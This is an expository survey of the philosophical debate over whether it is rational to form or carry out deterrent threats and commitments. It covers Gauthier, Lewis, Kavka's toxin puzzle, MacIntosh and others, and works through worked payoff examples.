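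The condition is harder to meet in a less cooperative population. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, *p* must be more than eleven times *q*, whereas if almost everyone is, just over twice *q* is enough. Among opaque people, who can only guess at one another's dispositions, *p* would be no greater than *q*. Constraint is then never advantageous, because the condition always requires *p* to be greater than *q*. Gauthier's case for constraint therefore depends on a factual claim about how well people can judge one another. In populations where they judge badly, his own reasoning favours straightforward maximization.

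The same analysis applies to the defender. Suppose each potential attacker detects her disposition to retaliate with probability *d* and otherwise behaves as if she had made no threat. The chance of attack is then 0.5 − 0.45*d*, and the disposition is worth −55 + 49.5*d*, which is better than −50 if *d* is more than about 0.1. She needs to be only slightly translucent for the disposition to benefit her, because a defender without it cannot pass for one who has it.

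This arithmetic does not show that it is rational to cooperate or to retaliate when the time comes. A constrained maximizer who has found a willing partner could get 1 by defecting but instead cooperates and gets *u*₂. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, summarizes *Morals by Agreement* as arguing that it is rational to acquire the disposition because doing so gives one the highest utility one can in practice obtain, and that once one has it, it is rational to act on it toward similar people. The formula supports only the first claim, so the argument needs the inheritance claim to establish the second.

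Cooperation and retaliation also differ in their payoffs, which could matter. A constrained maximizer who cooperates with another gets *u*₂, more than either would have got if both had defected. A defender who retaliates gets −110, worse than anything that could have happened to her if she had never made the threat. Gauthier later treated the two cases differently, and in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he acknowledges departing significantly in places from his earlier papers, including the one on deterrence.

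### Two acts and two verdicts

Lewis's *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* is largely a reply to the 1984 argument. He says he admires most of that paper but disagrees with one small part, the inference that an act is rational if the intention to do it is. He also does not infer that the intention is irrational because the act is. He judges the two separately and concludes that the defender should form the intention to retaliate but should not retaliate.

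Gauthier anticipated the objection that it can be rational to adopt an intention that would be irrational to act on. He answered that this position was really the same as his own, which Lewis denies. They agree that some acts would be irrational outside the context of deterrence. Gauthier holds that in that context some of these acts "result from rational intentions and so are rational", while Lewis holds that they are still irrational.

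Gauthier also called the objector inconsistent, arguing that nobody who accepts a deterrent policy can consistently reject the actions it requires. To avoid a misunderstanding, he explained that calling an action irrational means that one should not perform it. Lewis says he uses the word the same way. His two judgments are consistent because they are about different acts. Sadly, he adds, doing what one should may cause one to do something one should not.

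Lewis is right that he does not contradict himself. Someone can consistently approve of hiring a guard dog and disapprove of its biting the postman. But a defender who was sure to follow his advice at both stages would be like the myopic chooser, whose threat an attacker ignores. She would benefit from forming the intention, as he recommends, only if she might go on to carry out the threat against his advice. Gauthier wants a theory that a rational agent could follow throughout.

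The charge of inconsistency would succeed if the policy and the retaliation had to be judged as one. Gauthier regards carrying out the threat as an integral part of the policy of deterrence, so that one cannot approve of the policy and reject the retaliation. But a person can approve of a whole because of its other parts. The defender values the policy because it lowers the chance of attack by 45 percentage points, and she would gladly have it without the retaliation if she could.

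Lewis offers Gauthier a better argument than the one he finds in Gauthier's paper. The defender cannot give herself an intention to retaliate just by muttering "I shall". She would have to implant something in herself that would move her to retaliate, which would be a desire. Retaliating would then satisfy that desire, so it would be rational after all. Lewis replies that it would be rational only in the minimal sense that it fulfilled one of her desires. If the new desire did not fit with the others, retaliating would not serve her desires taken as a whole.

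MacIntosh agrees with Gauthier that retaliating can be rational, but he thinks that Gauthier and his critics wrongly assume that the agent's preferences stay fixed. He argues that if different preferences would serve an agent's present ones better, it is rational for her preferences to change. The defender should therefore come to prefer retaliating, and once she does, retaliating maximizes her expected utility in the ordinary way. This keeps the act-by-act view, but it changes the example, in which the defender still prefers −100 to −110.

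MacIntosh considers whether an intention that brings no new desire could still give her a reason to retaliate by working as a promise to herself. It would do so only if she cared about keeping such promises, and by hypothesis she cares only about the harms. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, also rejects the appeal to a promise to oneself, as well as Gauthier's argument that a rational intention makes the intended act rational.

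Lewis also asks how to judge the person, since two acts can receive opposite verdicts but the same person performs both. Officers who have sincerely formed the intention to retaliate have done the best thing for their country, and they now stand ready to massacre people for no purpose. Lewis considers them a mixture of good and evil and sees no need for a single verdict, which he leaves to those who believe in a Last Judgment. His title refers to a parallel case, in which the Devil promises to save seven souls in exchange for one. Anyone who accepts makes the greatest possible sacrifice and becomes a damned soul, with all the hatred of God that involves. Lewis's considered view is that the Devil has no such power and that a Christian should call the case bogus, as Lewis himself does with paradoxical nuclear deterrence.

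### The best disposition after the attack

Vorobej (1986), in *Gauthier on Deterrence*, objects to Gauthier on different grounds from Lewis. He grants, for the sake of argument, that an act is rational if having the disposition it expresses maximizes expected utility. The disposition to retaliate meets this condition before the attack. After the attack, it can no longer prevent anything and leads to −110, while the disposition to refrain leads to −100. By Gauthier's own standard, the defender should then have the disposition to refrain and act on it.

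The inheritance claim makes Gauthier's position worse. If a rational intention always makes the intended act rational, and retaliating is not rational, then intending to retaliate was never rational, and the defender is back at −50. Gauthier infers that the act is rational because the intention is, and Vorobej uses the same principle to infer that the intention is irrational because the act is.

MacIntosh considers replies Gauthier could make. One is that a rational person chooses her disposition once, taking into account that it might fail, and then abides by it. MacIntosh answers that after the attack, the most advantageous kind of person to be is one who does reconsider. Gauthier could also reply that if the person were free to reconsider, her intention would never have deterred anyone. That is true, but it shows only that she would have been better off unable to reconsider.

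Suppose the attack comes at noon and she can retaliate at one o'clock. On Gauthier's principle, she should be disposed in the morning to retaliate at one, but at half past twelve she should be disposed not to. MacIntosh finds no principled reason why the morning disposition should govern what she does, since the later one is closer to the act and suits her actual situation. Gauthier's defender could reply that only the morning disposition could affect whether she was attacked. MacIntosh regards this as wishful thinking again, because it explains why she would like to be bound by her earlier choice without giving her a reason to act on it now.

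She might escape the difficulty if her disposition were irrevocable, like a doomsday machine in her head. Vorobej's objection would then not apply to the decision to install it, since people install such devices to prevent attacks and not because they want them to go off. But if the device overrides her preferences at one o'clock, it is hard to say that she chooses to retaliate then, and Gauthier wants retaliation to be a free and rational choice when she makes it. MacIntosh considers redefining choice so that behaviour counts as chosen if it comes from a disposition the agent rationally chose. He concludes that this also fails, because at half past twelve she would choose a different disposition if she could.

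Gauthier has to reject Davion's general principle of reconsideration, under which a policy's consequences can justify it at any given time only if it makes some gain likely then or later. Davion accepts Gauthier's point that people have to coordinate their acts over time, but she thinks he misdescribes the choice, because someone who reassesses a policy is still assessing a policy and need not be judging acts one by one.

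She illustrates this with John Rawls's discussion of punishing the innocent. Framing an innocent man might do more good than harm on one occasion, but a policy of framing people would become known and destroy trust in the courts. In that case, judging the policy instead of the act leads to better results, which is the reason to judge that way. After a nuclear attack, the policy of retaliating can no longer produce good results. This makes Davion's principle attractive, but it leaves the defender as badly off as the act-by-act view does, because an attacker who knows that the defender accepts it will not believe her threat.

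### From the threat to the act, or back again

In *Nuclear Intentions*, the moral philosopher Gerald Dworkin (1985) groups writers by how they connect two questions: whether a threat is legitimate and whether carrying it out is. Kenny holds that it is wrong to threaten to use nuclear weapons because it would be wrong to use them. Kavka and Lewis treat the two questions as logically independent. Dworkin places himself with Gauthier among those who ask first about the threat and hold that if it is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification. But Dworkin is asking whether the threat is moral, while Gauthier is asking whether it is rational, and Dworkin disagrees with Gauthier's conclusion.

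Dworkin nevertheless thinks that both the threat and the use of nuclear weapons are impermissible. For parts of his argument he assumes that using them is morally and rationally forbidden, since they would kill children, hospital patients and the citizens of countries that had attacked nobody. Under the principle he shares with Gauthier, the threat and its execution are either both rational or both irrational, so this assumption counts against the threat. Gauthier therefore needs a reason to be more confident that the threat is rational than that retaliating is irrational. His reason is that −5.5 is better than −50, but −100 is just as plainly better than −110, which supports the view that retaliating is irrational.

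Legal theorists have a similar dispute about whether being justified in making a threat can justify carrying it out. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, gives the example of a police officer who warns a fleeing suspect that he will shoot. Shooting someone merely to stop him from running away would be excessive, yet under some rules the officer may shoot if the suspect ignores the warning. Larry Alexander and Warren Quinn both defend such practices by imagining a device that inflicts the threatened harm automatically. They argue that if it is legitimate to threaten a wrongdoer with harm, it is legitimate to program the device to inflict it, and that if this is legitimate, a person may inflict the harm himself.

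Finkelstein objects that Alexander's argument could justify far too much. As he accepts, it would allow a town to guard the courthouse lawn with an automatic machine gun, provided that it gave trespassers enough notice. She also thinks that using a machine removes the hardest part of the problem. When a device carries out the threat, the only decision is made in advance, and the benefits of prevention can justify it. A person who carries out the threat by hand has to decide again after prevention has failed. Finkelstein therefore assumes that someone must make this second decision, and uses Gauthier's theory of when it is rational to keep an assurance to try to justify it. She concedes that her account will not appeal to anyone who rejects his.

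## Whether one can sincerely intend what one will have reason not to do

Lewis advises the defender to intend to retaliate but not to do it. She can follow this advice only if she can intend to retaliate while believing that she will have conclusive reason not to. Kavka and Gauthier both think that a rational person cannot do this. If they are right, a defender who accepts the act-by-act view cannot make a sincere threat. The dispute therefore depends on what an intention is and how far people can control what they intend.

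According to Fumagalli's *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions* (2021), several philosophers hold that nobody can intend to do something while believing that she will not do it. Others doubt this. If the claim is true, a defender who thinks about her own rationality cannot intend to retaliate. She expects to do what she has most reason to do, and she knows that after an attack she will have most reason to refrain, so she believes she will refrain.

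Gauthier holds that rational people are able to do foolish things but avoid them because they see reasons against them. So the defender could retaliate, but she cannot sincerely threaten to, because a sincere threat requires her to intend to retaliate and to believe that she will.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka isolated this difficulty in 1983 with a case that involves no threat. An eccentric billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. Once paid, she may change her mind and keep the money without drinking. She may not arrange outside incentives for drinking, hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, or make herself forget the facts.

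Like the deterrent threat, the intention to drink brings a benefit whether or not the act follows, and the act itself only does harm. Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, so she has an excellent reason to want the intention. But by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. Since she knows this tonight, Kavka concluded that she cannot rationally form the intention, and so she gets nothing. He thought that reasons for acting constrain what people intend, much as evidence constrains what they believe. The prize gives her a reason to have the intention but no reason to drink. Similarly, if she were offered a million dollars to believe that she will do something she knows to be impossible, she would wish she believed it, but the offer would not help her believe it.

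Gauthier thinks that the rational person drinks the toxin. He imagines a device that would convince the billionaire that the woman will drink it. Just before midnight, assistants strap her to a couch and put a tube in her mouth, and a timer releases the toxin at eight in the morning. It would be rational for her to accept a miserable night and a day's illness for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational simply to make up her mind to drink, since that earns the same money without the miserable night.

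The comparison shows how much a firm intention would be worth to her, but the straps work by removing her choice in the morning. A woman who has only made up her mind must still pick up the vial, and, as Kavka said, she will have no reason to do so. MacIntosh illustrates the difference with variations on the puzzle. If the billionaire offered the million for drinking the toxin right now, she could easily intend to drink it. Similarly, a defender could easily intend to press a button that would guarantee automatic retaliation, because pressing it would be worth doing. MacIntosh concludes that people can arrange things that they cannot directly intend.

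Gauthier expects the reply that it would be rational to decide to drink, if one could, but still irrational to drink. He answers that this view gives the rational agent "the task of outwitting her own rationality". His answer repeats the argument from success, and it doesn't show that drinking serves any aim she has in the morning.

### Where the toxin differs from a failed threat

Someone could consistently agree with Gauthier about the toxin and still refuse to retaliate. Suppose the drinker gains 100 from the million and loses 10 from the illness, and retaliating also adds 10 to the defender's losses. The table compares the drinker with a defender whose threat has failed.

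| | Never forms the intention | Forms it and acts on it | Forms it and does not act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Threat, if the attack comes | −100 | −110 | −100 |

The drinker and the retaliator would each be 10 better off not acting. But the drinker has already gained from her intention, and even after drinking she is 90 better off than if she had never formed the intention. The retaliator's threat has failed, and if she retaliates she ends up worse off than an undefended country that suffers the same attack.

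The defender also learns something from the attack. Of the hundred possible attackers, only five would attack even if they expected retaliation. If an attacker believed her threat and attacked anyway, she can infer that he is one of the five and that her intention made no difference to him. The drinker learns nothing comparable in the morning, when she finds the money in her account as she expected. Gauthier came to think this difference matters, and his revised account of commitment starts from it.

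If a rational agent can intend only what she will have reason to do, and the benefit she has received can give her a reason, then she can intend to drink the toxin but may still be unable to intend to retaliate.

### Changing what one wants

Kavka's own solution was that the defender could corrupt herself, for example through the re-education programme mentioned earlier. According to Kroon, this implies that only people with a kind of rational or moral blindness could deter, and that in these circumstances one should encourage the blindness.

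In the example, the defender has to come to value revenge at more than 10. Suppose the programme gives her a taste for revenge worth 15. After an attack, retaliating is then worth −95 to her and refraining −100, so she will retaliate. If attackers can tell, the chance of attack falls to 0.05. By the values she had when she enrolled, her prospect is then worth −5.5, so the programme is worthwhile if its other disadvantages total less than 44.5. They could be large, because if her taste for revenge extended to ordinary quarrels, she would also retaliate in every dispute where she would lose less than 15 by it, and by her old values each of these retaliations would be a loss.

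She might try to avoid this by implanting only a desire to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Lewis allowed that fulfilling such a desire would be rational in a minimal sense. But if fulfilling it is worth 4, retaliating is worth −106 and refraining is still worth −100. Retaliating would fulfil that desire at the expense of others that matter more to her, so an attacker who knew this would not fear retaliation.

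A desire worth 15 would reverse the comparison, provided it really counted for that much among her aims. But a desire can move someone more strongly than its place among her aims justifies, as a smoker's craving does. According to MacIntosh, Kavka and Lewis both thought that a defender whose new desire did not fit with her other preferences should not act on it and should get rid of it.

MacIntosh therefore proposes that she revise her whole ranking of outcomes. At first she wants to minimize harm to everyone. She replaces this with a ranking that puts the least harm first unless someone attacks her, in which case it puts retaliation first. In the new ranking, retaliating after an attack might be worth −90 and refraining −100, so she will choose to retaliate.

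MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that an agent who comes to prefer retaliation in order to deter an attack need not drop that preference when deterrence fails. She adopted it as a means of avoiding harm, but she now prefers retaliation for its own sake. She no longer has her old preference, so it cannot give her a reason to change back. This also answers Vorobej's objection that the best disposition to have after an attack is the disposition to refrain, because that disposition is not best by her new preferences.

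One objection is that changing one's preferences in order to deter is like taking a bribe to believe something false. MacIntosh replies that believing something for money breaks the rule that beliefs should follow the evidence, and that he can find no comparable rule against changing basic preferences. He also argues, in *Retaliation Rationalized*, that someone can satisfy a preference by giving it up. A friend might offer a man something he badly wants, but only if he comes to want badly not to have it. If he changes, his original wish comes true, although he won't enjoy it. MacIntosh thinks this is enough, since people rationally make wills to benefit their families after they are dead. Likewise, the defender originally wanted less harm, and changing her preferences makes less harm likely.

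Another difficulty is that no threat could have deterred some attackers. The defender may learn after an attack that the attacker had already committed himself, so retaliating against him has no connection with deterrence. MacIntosh therefore refines the new preference so that the defender wants to retaliate only against attackers whom her readiness to retaliate would have deterred.

In the example of the hundred possible attackers, the five who attack despite her threat are exactly those it could not deter. Under this refinement, she therefore never wants to retaliate against anyone who attacks. The threat is then worth −5, because the extra loss of 0.5 disappears. But this works only if she can tell the attackers apart. If she can't, any attack that follows a believed threat will seem to come from one of the five. She won't retaliate, so the other forty-five will have nothing to fear.

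The refinement makes no difference if all possible attackers are alike and her threat lowers the chance that any of them will attack from 0.5 to 0.05. MacIntosh takes deterring to mean lowering the chance of attack, so every attacker counts as someone her readiness would have deterred. She will want to retaliate against whoever attacks, and the threat is again worth −5.5.

MacIntosh's proposal works only if she can change her ranking. He considers the view that people acquire basic preferences only through heredity and conditioning, and says that even then it may be rational to arrange the conditioning. In that case his proposal is close to Kavka's re-education, with a more precise aim.

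### A rational agent who might lose her temper

Kroon, who thinks that a fully rational agent can intend what she knows to be irrational, leaves the defender's values as they are.

Kroon argues that a rational person can be disposed to retaliate, even if rational people are by definition disposed to act rationally, because having a disposition does not require behaving accordingly in every possible circumstance. A glass is fragile even if, under freak conditions, its chemistry would change and it would survive a fall. Similarly, a person can be fully rational now even though she would act irrationally if she developed Alzheimer's disease. Nor is she irrational if she deliberately leaves such a weakness in place. Kroon's example is Smith, who would become psychotic, and dangerous to her enemies, if they did a certain thing to her. She turns down a cure because the prospect of her psychosis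 deters them.

Smith does not intend to do what she would do when psychotic, so her case does not show how a rational defender could intend to retaliate. The argument Kroon takes most seriously, which he connects with Kavka, is about how people form conditional intentions. To decide what she would do after an attack, the defender imagines that it has happened and reasons from the commitments she has now. She sees that retaliating would add to the misery and help nobody, so if she is rational, she decides against it.

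Kroon thinks this leaves out emotion. When the defender imagines an attack on her country, after everything she has done to prevent it, she becomes angry. In her imagination she chooses revenge, although she knows that choosing it in reality would be irrational. She then keeps the weapons and arranges procedures that make them easy to use, so that she could act on her anger. Her opponents can see this, and they can see that she still regards retaliation as stupid, but if they attacked, they would be betting their lives on her remaining sensible. According to Kroon, deterrence therefore relies on rationality being fragile, in that even a perfectly rational person can imagine losing it.

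One objection is that people are bad at predicting their own anger. Cinema audiences feel brave when they watch injustice on screen but might behave differently if they met it. Kroon admits this is a real difficulty for credible deterrence, especially when a country threatens to retaliate on behalf of an ally, as the United States did for Western Europe. He thinks anger is a more reliable guide when the attack is on one's own country.

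Another objection is that a defender who retaliates after deterrence fails shows that she wasn't fully rational after all. Kroon accepts that she will then be less than fully rational, but he attributes this to bad luck, since a twin with the same intention and the same clear view of the matter remains fully rational if nobody attacks her. He compares this with moral luck, the idea that events outside a person's control can affect how good or bad she is.

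Suppose the defender would retaliate out of anger one time in five. Any chance of retaliation above one in ten deters the attacker in the earlier table. If the other forty-four deterrable attackers are like him, the chance of attack falls to 0.05. The expected loss from retaliating after an attack is 2 instead of 10, so her expected utility is −5.1, slightly better than the −5.5 of a defender who would certainly retaliate.

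But the example excluded deterrence through possible rage. Kroon could answer that she plans for her anger and builds it into her threat, which distinguishes his account from Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. Even so, the attacker fears that her judgment will fail. Kroon allows that this state of mind may not be a rational intention, as his opponents argue, but he thinks it would still be a serious threat and that people who defend nuclear deterrence rarely need more. That may be true of governments, but it doesn't show that a defender whose anger plays no part can intend to retaliate.

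### Judging the whole course of action

Fumagalli, writing in *Theory and Decision*, defends rational choice theory against the charge that people who follow it do worse by their own preferences. He distinguishes an agent's global payoffs, which are all she gets over the course of a decision problem, from her subsequent payoffs, which are what she can get from the present choice onward. Intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it is the best plan she can successfully adopt if one counts global payoffs, but drinking it is a mistake if one counts only subsequent payoffs.

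He rejects Kavka's view that a rational agent cannot form such an intention, and also Gauthier's view that she always can. Whether she can depends on how much control she has over her intentions. Fumagalli replies to four objections:

- *Only later options are under her control.* A rational agent should therefore consider only subsequent payoffs. Fumagalli answers with a variant in which the woman gets the million for intending to give back one dollar of it afterwards. Giving back the dollar would lower her subsequent payoffs, but he finds it absurd to say that she cannot rationally intend to do so.
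- *An intention cannot create a reason for the intended act.* Otherwise people could give themselves reasons to do anything just by intending it. Fumagalli replies that her reason comes from the fact that forming the intention and acting on it belong to the best course of action open to her.
- *Real people cannot form such intentions.* Knowing that the act will be a mistake would undermine the intention. He replies that this is an empirical matter, and that however small her chance of succeeding, a large enough prize would make it rational to try.
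- *The calculations are too demanding.* Keeping track of earlier choices can be costly. He answers that in a short problem like the toxin puzzle the benefits can exceed the cost.

The one-dollar case is persuasive partly because a dollar matters so little. A supporter of the act-by-act view can say that the woman would be glad to have the intention but would still gain nothing by paying the dollar. The reply about trying shows only that the defender can have good reason to try to form the intention. If she has a chance *s* of forming it sincerely, and is no worse off when she fails than she would be without a threat, trying is worth −50 + 44.5*s*, before subtracting any burden of the attempt itself. If that burden is 1, trying is worthwhile when *s* is above about 2 per cent. But Kavka agreed that she has good reason to try, and denied that she could succeed and remain rational.

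Fumagalli defends rational choice theory by giving up the act-by-act view, holding that an act can be rational even if the agent knows it will lower her subsequent payoffs. He considers only decisions that do not involve other people's strategies, so applying his argument to threats goes beyond what he claims. Doing so also raises a question he leaves open, whether agents should maximize expected or actual payoffs. The two coincide in the toxin puzzle. For the defender, threatening and retaliating has the better expected global payoff, but if one of the five undeterrable attackers strikes, the defender's actual payoff is worse than if it had never made the threat.

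## Gauthier's revised test for keeping a commitment

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew the defence of nuclear retaliation he had made ten years earlier. He still held that a rational person can keep a commitment even when breaking it would serve her better. But he now thought that whether she should keep it depends partly on how the commitment has turned out.

On Gauthier's earlier view, the defender retaliates if making the threat was her best choice given what she knew at the time. He came to think that this test ignores what she has since learned. The attack shows that the threat was not in fact to her advantage, though it does not show that she reasoned badly. He could no longer see how disregarding that knowledge and retaliating would serve her aim.

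The point holds even for someone who expected her threat to fail. If success would bring a large gain and failure only a small loss, a threat may be worth making although it will probably be ignored. If it is ignored, she is in the situation she thought most likely, but she still learns that she would have done better to make no threat.

Someone who has to return a favour has not learned this. In an example Gauthier adapts from Hume, a farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later, and each would do better if they harvested together than alone. The neighbour will help her only if he expects her help in return, and he is a good judge of sincerity. She doesn't care about him, and she is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so she has no reputation to protect. She gives him what Gauthier calls an assurance, which commits her more than a mere statement of intention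 but lacks the moral weight of a promise. Once he has helped her, she would only lose by helping him, but the fact that she owes him help shows that her assurance worked.

When an assurance succeeds, its maker has to do the costly act she promised, but a successful threat never has to be carried out. Anyone deciding whether to carry out a threat therefore already knows that it has failed.

### The test

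If the farmer chooses act by act, she will not return the help. Her neighbour knows this, so they harvest separately and both do worse. Gauthier argues that it wouldn't help her if the weight of her reasons changed over time, so that the whole arrangement mattered most when she gave the assurance and the burden of helping mattered most when her turn came. If she knows now which reason will weigh most later, she knows that she will not help, so she cannot sincerely say that she will.

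Gauthier looks for a rule that would let the farmer give the assurance, and bases it on intentional compatibility. A later act is intentionally compatible with an earlier one if the agent could have done the earlier act while intending to do the later one. A traveller can buy a ticket to Boston while intending to stay at home, so staying at home is compatible with having bought it. The farmer could not have given a sincere assurance while intending not to help, so refusing to help is incompatible with having given it.

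Gauthier rejects as too strict the simplest rule, which would allow only acts that are compatible with everything the agent has done. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend tomorrow come what may, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an interview that matters greatly to her future. If her friend would hardly mind, breaking the promise is rational.

He then considers requiring compatibility only with her earlier *rational* acts, but this is too lax. Suppose she offers $100 for something that she should have known the owner would sell for $50. Once she has it, she could reason that her offer was irrational, so she need not pay. But nobody would sell to a buyer who pays only if she still thinks her offer was the best she could have made.

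What separates the two cases is how she would have done without the commitment. She would have been better off not promising to meet her friend. If the object is worth $100 to her, she would not have been better off making no offer, although a lower offer would have been better still. Gauthier's test is therefore to compare two expectations:

- how well her life will go if she does the best thing still compatible with her commitment;
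- how well it would have gone if she had made no such commitment.

Under Gauthier's revised test, an agent should keep a commitment if doing so leaves her at least as well off as she would have been had she made none. Otherwise the commitment was foolish, and she should do whatever is best from now on. That may still mean keeping her word, for example if breaking it would ruin her reputation. Parfit, who rejects both this view and Gauthier's earlier one, states it in terms of dispositions. On his reading, Gauthier holds that it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better.

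The test leaves out the option of taking the benefit and then breaking the commitment. The farmer would do best by accepting her neighbour's help and not returning it, but the test compares only helping each other with harvesting alone. Helping each other is better for her, so she returns the help. In the toxin puzzle, drinking leaves the woman at 90 and never forming the intention would have left her at 0, so she drinks.

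### Why a single threat fails

Gauthier compares the harvest case with another story about two farms. A farmer's land lies between her neighbour's and the public road, and both use the stretch of lane from her farm to the road. They have always maintained it together. The neighbour now proposes to stop, because he knows that she needs the lane and will maintain it without him. She threatens to let it fall into disrepair if he stops.

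If the threat works, she gets what she most wants. If he stops anyway, she can maintain the lane alone, as she would have had to without the threat, or she can carry out the threat. Carrying it out would leave them with no usable lane, which is worse for both of them. It would also leave her worse off than if she had never made the threat, so it fails the test. She can see this beforehand, so she cannot sincerely make the threat.

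The defender's threat fails in the same way. Retaliating leaves her at −110, and she could have expected −50 if she had made no threat. Inferring that this attacker would have struck anyway would not help her, because she would then compare −110 with −100. In general, she loses *a* + *c* if she retaliates and could have lost at most *a* without a threat, so retaliating fails whenever *c* is above 0.

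For Gauthier, a threat is partly a commitment to do something that would leave the threatener worse off. Threats made one at a time are therefore normally foolish, unless the threatener discovers that she misjudged how much she would lose. He conceded that on this account his defence of deterrence was mistaken, which he found somewhat embarrassing but not entirely unwelcome.

MacIntosh (2013) recalls in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that some critics thought the conclusion about retaliation was so absurd that it also refuted Gauthier's argument for cooperation. The revised test lets Gauthier keep that argument, the part of his theory he cared about most, without accepting retaliation. But the defender is back at −50, as she was on the act-by-act view.

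### A useful promise that also fails

The test rules out some promises too. Gauthier imagines a version of the harvest in which the farmer doesn't know how much of a burden returning the help will be. There is a 0.8 chance that mutual help will turn out well for her and a 0.2 chance that it will turn out badly. She finds out which only after her neighbour has helped.

| | Value to the neighbour | Value to the farmer |
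|---|---|---|
| He doesn't help | 9 | 5 |
| He helps, she returns it, and her luck is good | 10 | 8 |
| He helps, she returns it, and her luck is bad | 10 | 0 |
| He helps and she does not return it | 0 | 10 |

If she promises to help whatever happens, and keeps her word, she can expect 6.4 (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0). Without his help she gets 5, so the promise is worth making. But if she is unlucky, returning the help would leave her at 0. She would have had 5 if she had promised nothing, so by the test she should not help.

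Since she knows this in advance, she can sincerely assure him only that she will return his help if her luck is good. That assurance is worth 8 to him (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0). He gets 9 by not helping her, so he doesn't help. An unconditional assurance would have been worth 10 to him. Because she cannot give one, she gets 5 instead of an expected 6.4, and he gets 9 instead of 10.

MacIntosh notes that the risk can also come from the other person. One person might make it 80 per cent likely that he will cooperate first, on condition that another makes it certain that she will cooperate second. She might then have to cooperate knowing that he has just defected. Her commitment looks like a promise but has the structure of a threat, since keeping it may leave her worse off than if she had never made it. The test excludes such commitments, whether they are promises or threats.

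### Commitments as parts of a policy

Gauthier found this limitation too severe and tried to loosen it. People commit to policies as well as to single acts. A firm may have a policy of retaliating against any competitor that cuts its prices. If it made a threat under that policy, failing to carry it out would violate the policy. The firm should then ask whether it is better off retaliating than it would have been without the policy.

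Suppose a firm has ten rivals. Without a policy of retaliation, each rival would undercut it and cost it 10, for a total loss of 100. With a known policy of retaliation, each rival has only a 1 in 100 chance of undercutting it. If one does, the firm loses 10 from the undercutting and 15 from the price war that follows, or 25 in all. The firm's expected loss under the policy is therefore 2.5.

Now one rival undercuts the firm and the other nine do not. If the threat to that rival had been a single commitment, retaliating would fail the test, because it would leave the firm at −25 and the firm could have been at −10 without the threat. As part of the policy, retaliating passes, because −25 is better than the −100 the firm would have had without the policy. It would pass even after a third failure, when the firm would be at −75. Since the firm can foresee that it will have reason to retaliate,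 it can sincerely make the threats.

Suppose instead that a failed threat would cost the firm 210. The policy still looks good in advance, with an expected cost of 21 and about a nine in ten chance that no rival will ever undercut the firm. But if the threat failed and the firm retaliated, it would end up at −210, compared with −100 if it had never adopted the policy. It should therefore not retaliate, and since it knows this beforehand, it cannot sincerely adopt the policy.

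Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the person who made it, outweighing everything she had gained or was likely to gain from her policy of making threats. He concludes that a rational agent cannot knowingly and sincerely make such a threat, however small the chance that it will fail, and that rational deterrence has limits he had not recognised before.

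The defender's threat is hard to place in this scheme. Her loss of 110 is only slightly greater than the loss from an unanswered attack, but with one enemy she has no other successes to offset it. If she faced three such enemies, she could expect to lose 150 without a policy of retaliation. If one attacked and the other two never did, retaliating would leave her at −110 and would pass the test. With two enemies, the comparison would be −110 against −100, and retaliating would fail. A government that had deterred several enemies could therefore have reason to carry out a threat that would be foolish for a government with only one enemy, even if the attack and the retaliation were identical.

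Even under the revised test, retaliating gains the firm nothing once the last rival has made its choice, and refraining would leave it at −10 instead of −25. A supporter of the act-by-act view will say that the other nine rivals have already been deterred and that a price war with the tenth cannot add to that benefit. Gauthier can answer that the firm got the benefit only because it was willing to fight the price war. But the defender's single threat also lowered the chance of attack only because she was willing to retaliate, and he no longer thinks that is enough to make her retaliation rational. The firm's case differs in that it is still better off overall after retaliating, so the argument depends on whether being better off overall is a reason to do something that makes one worse off.

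The benefits of a threat policy also depend on how other people respond. Gauthier suggests that it may be rational to adopt a policy of resisting threats. Making threats might then be irrational among fully rational people, and threat policies would be useful only against people who are not fully rational. He leaves the question open, but says this may be what distinguishes threats from assurances.

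He also admits that his new account shares a fault he had criticised in the act-by-act view. A sincere apocalyptic threat might save someone from serious misfortune, but she would be unable to make it because she is rational. He considers returning to his earlier theory, which would let her make the threat. But if the threat failed, she would have to persist in a course she could see was leading her to disaster. He concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent who acts on them successfully will do best as judged from every point in her life.

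### Whether the test changes anything

MacIntosh argues that the revised theory gives the same verdicts as the standard one on promises as well as threats. He extends an objection that he and Vorobej had raised against the earlier theory, which was that the best disposition to have after an attack is the disposition not to retaliate. Once the neighbour has helped with her harvest, the farmer could form a new intention to let him harvest alone. She would do better by forming and acting on that intention than by never forming it, so the theory supports it at that point. The neighbour can foresee this and will not help her.

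Gauthier has an answer to this version of the objection. The agent's assurance still restricts what she may choose. Because it has served her well, Gauthier's test requires her to act compatibly with it, which rules out the new intention. MacIntosh's summary of the test does not mention this requirement.

But the objection can be made against the requirement itself. Gauthier recommends his way of deliberating because a person who uses it can expect her life to go better. That is true of the farmer until her neighbour has helped her. Afterwards she would do better to deliberate without the restriction, and she still judges ways of deliberating by the same desires. MacIntosh thinks that as long as those desires persist, it will be rational to have one intention before other people have acted and a different one afterwards. Gauthier suggested to him in correspondence that someone whose commitments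 lapsed like this would not have the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, and takes this to show that the most advantageous way of deliberating is not the one Gauthier describes.

MacIntosh also questions whether Gauthier should have given up threats. An agent who refuses to make a threat protects herself from an unlikely disaster but may expose herself to a much likelier one. The firm that cannot adopt the riskier policy accepts a sure loss of 100 to avoid a policy with an expected loss of 21. He says that Gauthier's new agents in effect choose the intentions whose worst possible outcome is mildest, whereas his earlier ones maximized expected utility.

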